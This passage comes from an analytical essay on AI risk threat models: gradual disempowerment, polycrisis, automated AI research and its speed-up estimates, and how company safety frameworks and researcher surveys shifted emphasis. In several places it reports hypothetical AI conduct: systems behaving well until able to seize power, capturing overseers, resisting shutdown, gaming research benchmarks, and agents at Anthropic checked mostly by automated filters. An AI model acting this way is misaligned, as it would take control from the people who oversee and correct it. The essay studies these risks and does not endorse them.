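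The earlier versions have the same requirement. Critch's story begins with software that combines language processing with planning. When Ben Pace summarised the debate about Christiano's post in 2020, one reply, headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, objected to this misreading.

In one respect, gradual disempowerment requires more of AI than a takeover does. A takeover might need only a few extraordinarily capable systems that succeed once. Replacing people throughout the economy would require cheap, dependable systems in almost every trade, including physical ones, though they wouldn't have to be better than the best humans. No such systems existed when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, so they were writing about future AI, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had. The late arrival of agents delayed both dangers.

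Culture is a partial exception, because a chatbot can change what people believe just by talking to them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat developed an emotional and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney was a piece of culture that spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

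*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for something similar in real conversations with language models. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where, for example, AI use leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own. Merely taking an AI system's advice does not count. Such effects could add up if human-AI teams with distorted values outcompeted teams without AI, but the paper describes the danger in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and pervasive. The economic part of that process requires agents, though chatbots could start the cultural part.

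### Would people notice, and could they stop it?

People living through such a change would also have AI advisers. Honest advisers could warn a voter that a proposed law would weaken her representation, or tell an investor that his profits came from fraud. This objection does not apply to Christiano's scenario, in which the advisers are themselves manipulative, but that scenario assumes that people have failed to build AI that tries to do what they want.

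Kulveit and colleagues can't reply that way, because they claim that the problem remains even if every system does what its designers intend. They reply instead that seeing the problem isn't enough to stop it. A minister may understand that automating the civil service weakens voters, and do it anyway because a rival country has. This is a good reply to the claim that people would notice the problem, but a weaker one to the claim that they would resist it, since advisers could also help negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and tools for collective bargaining. How much these would achieve probably depends on timing, because people can bargain only while they have something to withhold.

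Relying on a good AI adviser may also make people less able to manage without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model that compares what a person could have achieved alone, judged by their original goals, with what they can expect to achieve while interacting with an AI adviser. As the person complies more with the adviser, the result they could secure by ignoring it gets worse, even though their goals haven't changed. A benevolent adviser may still leave them better off overall, but a society where nobody can manage without the advice has lost a safeguard, even if everyone is better off. The paper shows that this is possible in a model but doesn't show how often it happens.

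In August 2026, Jedlička made a broader attack on the mechanism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the public in their accounts hardly reacts. In the past, he argues, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers under threat today are often highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

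Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development, which he calls a social singularity. He also expects regions to diverge. He thinks the European Union and China are unlikely to follow the American path, because the EU has a long tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy.

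Jedlička is surely right that the process wouldn't be smooth, but older accounts also include resistance. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, and he expects states that slow down to fall behind. The historical examples are also less reassuring than they look. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and the screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts, which full replacement would take away. Resistance is thus most effective early on, when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička also expects it to meet opposition from people who earn their living from AI.

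Regional divergence is a bigger problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the outcome as global and permanent. They answer that a country which limits AI to protect its people would fall behind countries that don't. But a country can grow more slowly than its neighbour without being conquered by it. For their conclusion to hold, the gap would have to become so wide that the slower country could no longer defend itself, or that its own citizens demanded a change of policy. Nobody has shown that it would. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual path for years before unrest broke out, and that the result could still be disempowerment or takeover.

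### Where the slow path ends

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment isn't a separate danger, because it turns into a more familiar one before it is complete. A fully automated company in Critch's production web can serve its shareholders faithfully and still compete with any other, so competition removes the workers but not necessarily the owners. Likewise, a government whose officials command obedient AI soldiers is a human dictatorship. The argument about revenue and labour therefore supports the prediction that a few people will gain power more directly than the prediction that everyone will lose it.

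The stronger conclusion holds only if the people at the top lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they might, because AI labour would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee and because owners would also be under competitive pressure. They cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't protect the owners' power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy, for example, lost out to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong starting position. The aristocrats lost power to other people, however, so their example doesn't show that owners can lose power to machines.

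In the second half of his post, Christiano describes how a gradual loss of human influence could end in a sudden takeover. Training might produce systems that seek influence and, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, behave well until they no longer need to. These systems would stay useful as long as people could recover from a mass failure of automation. They would lose their reason to cooperate when recovery became impossible, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, and military leaders might find that their orders were not carried out.

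A single AI agent could also cause gradual disempowerment without any competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare might still have reason to capture the people who oversee it, because a measure of welfare puts so little weight on their ability to overrule the system.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) examines how slow and sudden dangers could combine. He assumes a world much like the present one, in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and AI agents are common but none is as insatiable as Bostrom's paperclip machine. He argues that several moderate harms could together do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because some weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest. Repeated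 cyberattacks use up money and attention, much as Covid left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Wealthy people can buy protection from many of the effects, so they have less reason to act.

Bales thinks this could lead to extreme concentration of power or to a gradual loss of control like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. It could also make a takeover easier. An AI system that already runs much of a country's administration and defence has far less left to seize, so it wouldn't need to be as capable as the machine in the classical scenario. An attempt would also be less risky, so even a system with a mild interest in power might make one. A divided, exhausted society would also be slower to notice and respond.

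His paper deliberately considers only how things could go wrong, and he claims only that the result is plausible enough to study. He notes that harms can also offset each other, for instance when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation, the kind of corrective feedback Jedlička finds missing elsewhere. Christiano cautions that a society good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm it into doing more.

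If people have already handed over most of the power, a possibility Bales raises, an AI system could take the rest without the rapid capability gain that the classical scenario of sudden takeover requires. Gradual AI progress is therefore weaker evidence against a takeover than it would be if people kept the important jobs for themselves.

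## Automated AI research: why one kind of work came to matter most

While gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in almost every trade, automated AI research requires AI that can replace them only in building AI. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky imagined the process starting with an AI that modified itself. In newer accounts, it starts when an AI company hands its programming to agents, and at first people still decide what the agents work on.

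### From coding to judgement

The best-known account is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. The nonprofit's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI the year before. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the scenario's supplement on the speed of progress, divides AI research into two kinds of work. One is choosing experiments, which includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. The other is carrying them out, which means writing the code, running it and watching for problems.

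Agents take over the second kind first, starting with the code. Human scientists then direct large teams of agents, and research speeds up. The agents still lack what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments deserve scarce computing time, so some of the research goes into developing it. Once agents have taste, no step has to wait for a person. Each generation of systems builds the next, until the company has AI far better than any human at every cognitive task.

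Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he expects the outside world to have changed little by then, because the companies aim to automate AI research before law or anything else. Most people would still be doing their usual jobs. A government that judged AI by its effect on the economy would see little reason to hurry.

### Why research, when agents fail at so much else

In an interview published with the scenario, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether an AI system could organise a happy hour at his office by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo guessed that one could, but unreliably. His co-author Scott Alexander said this mattered little to their forecast, which focuses on coding (Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*). They think automated coding would start the acceleration of AI research, and much faster research could then fix whatever agents still do badly.

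Coding suits the way companies train agents. A lot of code already exists to learn from, and a program passes or fails its tests, often within seconds. A company can therefore produce practice problems in bulk and score the answers automatically, as reinforcement learning requires. Judging whether a research project contributed much to its field is harder and may take years.

Tests also help an agent correct mistakes while it works. An agent that gets 95% of steps right almost never finishes a 100-step task if it can't repair its mistakes. If tests let it catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and it finishes the task about 61% of the time. An agent booking a venue has no such tests and doesn't get this feedback until the event.

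AI research also happens on the company's own servers. The agents don't need robot arms or licences, and the people supervising them are unusually good at spotting software faults. So a model with generally poor agency may still have enough for this job.

### What the speed-ups amount to

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the first milestone a superhuman coder. It does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best coder, and it needs so little computing power that 5% of the company's total can run 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. They measure its effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress (more ability from the same computing power) as five weeks without it. The forecast assumes that the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used to train models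 stops growing.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, or 0 with a 15% chance | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human at all AI research | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
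| Superintelligence, vastly better at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The first gap, for example, covers four years of human research, which would take almost ten months at five times the speed and two months at 25 times. Because the multiplier rises along the way, the simulated median falls between the two, at about four months. By this reasoning, more than a century of human research fits into 13 months. The forecast is very uncertain, though. The 80% interval for the last date runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance that the process stalls for decades.

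The multiplier is only 5, even though coding itself is assumed to speed up about 100-fold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gains that faster coding would still bring. The company could concentrate its chips on the most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing time (1.2 to 2) and test more per experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They multiply these gains, reduce the result to 5.8 because identical copies of an AI share blind spots, and round down to 5.

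The same method gave 417 for the full AI researcher. They thought this was too high and instead relied on informal surveys, including one with eight respondents and another with five, which gave about 25. Because the method overshot about 17-fold at the second milestone, it isn't strong support for the estimate of 5 at the first, and they count this as a reason to think that 5 may be too high. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had. Much of the delay came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

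The multipliers also apply only to algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute, which faster programming doesn't accelerate. If the two halves simply add up and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a fivefold gain in algorithms makes overall progress

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

times as fast. Kokotajlo told Patel 2.5, which leaves out the second term and would be right if compute stopped growing. The discrepancy hardly matters at the next milestone, where the two figures are 13 and 12.5. For outsiders, the difference between 3 and 13 matters a great deal. A legislature that takes a year to pass a law would fall three years behind at the first speed and 13 years behind at the second, measured at today's pace.

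### What the companies measured in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. Claude did not work without people in any area Anthropic measured.

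Anthropic calculates this index itself from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Outsiders may eventually be able to check it, since the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own staff (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). But even a perfectly accurate index would measure Claude's share of the work, not the pace of progress. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

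Measures of output have a similar problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people have to review code before a company can safely use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law, by which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that remain slow.

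Researchers can also estimate how much more they get done with AI. Anthropic's staff put the gain at about four times in spring 2026, while technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates deserve little trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

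Tests of ability mostly fit the expected order, with models better at execution than at judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that models now generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

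Models' research judgement is also improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing well at a given point in a project still falls short of running the whole project. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research and finds weaknesses in both taste and execution.

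### Whether the process can feed itself

Faster research doesn't have to lead to an explosion, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company's staff and computing power stopped growing. In their model, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research effort
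- how strongly research effort responds to more capable models
- how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

They estimate the first at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher (the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) has to make research about 15% more productive.

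The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when measured gains from AI coding tools were close to zero, and Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive in that period, each point corresponded to a productivity increase of about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, each point corresponded to an increase of about 4%.

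But 9% is an average, and the value of a point was probably rising over the period. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out, and the companies may not have it either. So the calculation is decent evidence that the process wasn't self-sustaining for most of 2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

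The pace of progress may not be enough to tell whether AI self-improvement is compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement somewhat like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares how strongly each improvement feeds into the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. A company could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be rapid while the number stayed below 1, for example because the company had bought a large number of chips.

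Forecasters were more doubtful than people in the industry. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that by 2029 effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, because a system might be able to build its successor without making the work much faster.

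### Chips and taste as bottlenecks

Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back. His contacts told him that only 20 or 30 people at a leading company work on the core of pre-training. If more researchers helped so much, he asked, why didn't companies hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard and retrain them? Kokotajlo agreed that extra copies of an AI researcher bring steeply diminishing returns. His estimate depends on AI researchers thinking faster and, above all, choosing better experiments. In one of the small surveys, the median respondent thought that a company would progress about six times as fast with staff who were all as good as its best researcher as with staff who were all as good as its median one.

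Computing power is a more serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this shortage. They guess that it would cut a 30-fold speed-up to about sevenfold, and that better choices would then recover some of the lost speed.

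It is unclear whether that allowance is big enough. A study of how far research labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive. There is also evidence that many past algorithmic improvements worked best at large scale. If so, better algorithms would be of limited use without more chips. More chips may be hard to get, since local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

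AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power. If agents can eliminate almost all of the computing power the second one needs but can't improve the first, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, and an outsider could easily mistake one for the start of an explosion.

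The other limit is research taste. Patel suggested that agents would find ways to cheat on whatever benchmark was used to measure good research. Kokotajlo answered that the agents could build new benchmarks, and that most of the feedback they need comes from experiments inside the data centre. His reply is less convincing here, because an agent that cheats on one benchmark may not be a good choice to design the next.

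His better reply is that a bottleneck can delay the process without stopping it. He and Lifland give a 30% chance that the step from coder to full researcher is an unsolved scientific problem that more training of the same kind wouldn't fix. They guess that human researchers would need 2 to 15 years to solve it. At five times the speed, solving it would take roughly five months to three years.

### Research as a source of the missing agency

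The takeover scenario of 2008 and 2014 requires a highly agentic system from the start. In AI 2027, the first systems need only enough agency to write and test code, because the faster research that follows can produce the rest. In the first half of the scenario's 2027, the agents lack research taste and perhaps organisational skill, but the company fixes this sooner because the agents do the routine work. Kokotajlo expects later breakthroughs to include systems that learn on the job from as little data as a person needs. Such systems could probably manage the long, unfamiliar tasks that defeated earlier models. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI 2027 scenario leads to an AI takeover by 2030.

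A takeover therefore remains part of this threat model, but it comes later. The model also makes two other steps in the classical scenario more plausible. Rapid gains in capability no longer depend on a system deciding to improve itself, which Salib thought a rational AI might hesitate to do, because people order the work at first. Concealment may also become easier. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it took effect, and another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of those. The filters may be very good, but people would be relying on them to notice if the agents building the next model had aims of their own.

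The argument is weakest at the step from better research to general agency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy, and they consider an acceleration in the narrow kind more likely in the near term. Such an acceleration might produce great progress in software and mathematics while leaving agents mediocre at messy work that nobody can check quickly. A company could then have an AI that programs better than any human but no system able to seize power. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very little data, which could quickly make its successors broadly capable. In that case, the everyday failures that now reassure people about AI agents would give little warning, because they could persist until shortly before agents became dangerous.

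## How far emphasis moved, and what else could explain it

Records that the same organisations kept over several years are a fairer test of whether emphasis moved than essays from before and after ChatGPT, which anyone could select to show a shift. AI companies have published and revised safety rules since 2023, and the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers some of the same questions repeatedly since 2016. These records show a change, but it is smaller than is usually claimed, and part of it came too early for chatbots to have caused it.

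### What the companies promised to test for

An AI company's safety framework lists the abilities the company will test its models for and the precautions it will take when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model reached the top level of autonomy, called critical, if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, get itself out past OpenAI's security, or do AI research with no human help.

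The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a new list of research categories, along with autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and obtains the resources to keep running without human help. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for these categories, but did not promise to measure them at every major release.

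Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already taken a similar step. Both companies' first frameworks had a threshold for models that could begin to sustain and copy themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with ones for automated AI research, but kept a lower autonomy checkpoint that prompts further testing. DeepMind dropped its threshold in February 2025 and added exploratory warning levels for deceptive reasoning.

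| Date | Company | Abilities with a formal threshold | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Catastrophic misuse, early autonomy | Signs of self-copying count toward the threshold |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Replication and escape are at the critical level |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research | Running copies of itself on resources it acquired is a threshold |
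| October 2024 | Anthropic | Weapons, AI research | Autonomy becomes a checkpoint |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research | Exploratory levels for deceptive reasoning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy and replication go to a research list |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | As in February, plus harmful manipulation | New protocols for models that might resist direction or shutdown |

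Within about six months, all three companies stopped treating replication as a separate threshold, and all ended up with a threshold for automated AI research. This is the clearest change in the record. Emphasis on misuse grew much less because it was prominent from the start. Misuse accounted for three of OpenAI's four categories in 2023 and two of its three in 2025. Even the 2023 text on model autonomy begins with people using autonomous models for large-scale misuse, before mentioning models that escape or improve themselves.

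OpenAI gave automated AI research its own category, but also raised the threshold for rating a model critical. In 2023 a model would have qualified if it could, for example, find and confirm by itself a change that doubled computing efficiency. Under the 2025 rules it must be a superhuman research scientist, or must have produced new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calculates that about three generations could pass before the company knew that the second condition had been met. That condition is only a backstop, but a company that adds a danger to its main list can still react to it later than before.

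OpenAI also demoted autonomy less than it appears from the table. It still considered what an autonomous model might do, but mostly as something that makes the other dangers worse. A model that reaches a high level in any tracked category can require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment if it also has long-range autonomy. The cybersecurity category covers models that could break out of OpenAI's own test environments and monitoring. And if replication proves to be a serious danger by itself, OpenAI plans to move it back to the tracked list.

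DeepMind partly reversed course in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes new protocols for misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. DeepMind attached these protocols to its thresholds for AI research because it reasoned that a model able to speed up research would probably work inside the development process, where undirected action could do the most damage. It therefore extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments. The update also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. The two companies had similar models and access to the same research but made opposite decisions, so something other than the models' abilities must have influenced at least one of them.

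Gradual disempowerment is not among OpenAI's eight tracked and research categories. It had a substantial literature by 2025, but that literature had no visible effect on what OpenAI tests for. The shift in emphasis among people who write about AI risk therefore differed from the shift in company rules, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

The frameworks also provide no evidence about the years before language models, since the earliest dates from ten months after ChatGPT. Government-backed reviews start even later. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. Both classify cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, and the later one still cites work on human extinction and disempowerment.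 These similarities are mild evidence against a large shift in emphasis between the two dates.

### Researchers had doubts before ChatGPT

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 specialists in AI safety and governance how an AI catastrophe would be most likely to happen, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". One scenario was a single hostile system that quickly takes over the world. Two came from Christiano's post, one from each half, and the last two were war and deliberate misuse.

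The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Although these medians are similar, individual respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the options. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

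In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single-system takeover since their first year in the field. GPT-3, the model that first made language models widely known, had come out only two months before the survey, so the weak agency of chatbots can't have caused this change. Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may have come to think other catastrophes would happen first, without finding the premises of the takeover scenario any less plausible.

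The same specialists didn't dismiss misaligned AI in general. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the single-system scenario and the two from Christiano. But the single-system scenario, the best-known version of the danger, got no more probability than the alternatives, although Clarke and colleagues note that it had received far more scrutiny than any of them. They add that most of the alternatives had been taken seriously only for the previous four years or so.

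Emphasis in 2020 therefore did not match specialists' opinions. Some of the later growth in attention to other threats may have come from this gap closing, without new evidence or any further change of mind. The survey is small, its options overlap, and its definition of a catastrophe also covers futures in which people use too little AI. Clarke and colleagues say the results should be treated with caution. Still, the survey counts against the claim that specialists mostly believed in sudden takeover until ChatGPT.

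### The same questions before and after

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey came just before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 survey followed about fourteen months later, so they are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The results up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2024 results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

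| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment: mean (median) | 15.7% (5%) | 16.2% (5%) | 18.3% (10%) |
| Chance that loss of control over AI causes the same: mean (median) | 20.5% (10%) | 19.4% (10%) | – |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad: mean | 14% | 9% | – |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly right: median answer | 41–60% | 41–60% | – |
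| Spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | – | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion deserves the same | – | 79% | 77% |

The mean answer about loss of control fell by only about one percentage point and the median didn't move, which suggests that ChatGPT hadn't persuaded researchers that a machine without agency was nothing to fear. The median answer about an intelligence explosion had been the same since 2016. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, which is some evidence that it had persuaded them, but the median hardly changed and the question didn't specify a cause.

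The second row of the table also shows how imprecise these estimates are. Researchers who were asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities than those who were asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. A change of one or two percentage points between surveys therefore means very little, and even the rise in the median from 5% to 10% in 2024 may partly reflect people's habit of answering in round numbers.

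When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, misuse ranked highest. Besides the two scenarios in the table, 73% of researchers in 2023 were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and as many were about authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. In 2024, 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. But concern about misuse fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, if it changed at all. These answers show what researchers worried about, but they aren't evidence that the worries had moved. They also don't separate how likely researchers thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be.

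One question in the 2023 survey, about the traits of AI systems in 2043, bears more directly on agency. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits with a median below even odds. Yet 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, about as many as expected them to talk like a human expert on most topics (81.4%). At a time when agents failed at most tasks longer than a few minutes, these researchers expected competent systems within twenty years but doubted that those systems would act to gain power.

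Readers can learn little about particular threat models from the headline figures on extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She is right, but van Erven's complaint applies here, because two researchers can both answer 10% when one is thinking of a plague and the other of Bostrom's machine. If they exchanged views the next year, the average would stay the same. The question about loss of control is the only one of these in which the cause is specified.

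### New people in the conversation

Far more people discussed AI catastrophe after ChatGPT, and that growth could have changed the emphasis without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people discussed the subject in 2020 and 60 of them ranked AI takeover as the top danger. If 900 more people join and 90 of them rank takeover first, the share who do so falls from 60% to 15%, even though their number rises from 60 to 150.

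The figures are invented, but surveys of different groups do differ in roughly this way. The specialists of 2020 gave half of their probability to misaligned AI, but few researchers in the wider field mention it unprompted. A British team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, the most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named an existential threat. That doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud next year.

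Even some signatories of the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, were worried about misuse. *Why They're Worried* (2023), an interview study of expert signatories, found that several considered AI-generated misinformation one of the most relevant and urgent risks in the field. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, worried about propagandists using AI to manipulate politics. Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to the view that AI would escape human control, though journalists and critics often read it as a warning about that.

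Experts on AI risk are similarly divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which a team at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks most concerned them over the following five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, centralised power by 23.5%, and dangerous AI capabilities by 21.6%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, about half the share of the most popular choice. The five-year horizon also favours misuse over dangers that depend on better agents.

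The order changed when the same experts judged how severe the harms would be. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities first among the five worst, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. That category includes autonomy and self-improvement, and its harms could come from misuse or misalignment, so it can't be counted toward either. A much smaller survey from October 2026, which the Romanian site Playtech describes in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, found a similar mix of concerns. Most of its 103 researchers expected the major risks to come from how people use AI and from its social effects, but 30.4% also found it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

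Governments were the most powerful newcomers. In 2023 they already had departments for biological weapons and computer security but none for AI that escapes human control, so companies that wanted their approval may have had a reason to talk mainly about weapons. OpenAI did say in 2025 that feedback from the US government and its partners helps it choose which risks to track. But it had also raised autonomy with governments in 2023. Its update for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn named autonomous replication as one of four risks it planned to track. Aleksander Madry, speaking for the company to the US Senate, also listed model autonomy among its four priorities.

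Government interest may later have turned general worries into specific tests, budgets and points of contact, but it doesn't explain the initial choice of topics.

### What a company can measure

Some dangers are easier to write rules about than others. A tester can ask a model a hundred questions about viruses and compare its answers with an expert's. Nobody can run a hundred takeovers. A company that has to decide before each release whether a model is safe will prefer dangers with a test attached, and OpenAI made that preference official in April 2025. It would track a capability only if the resulting risk met five criteria:

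- plausible, so that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
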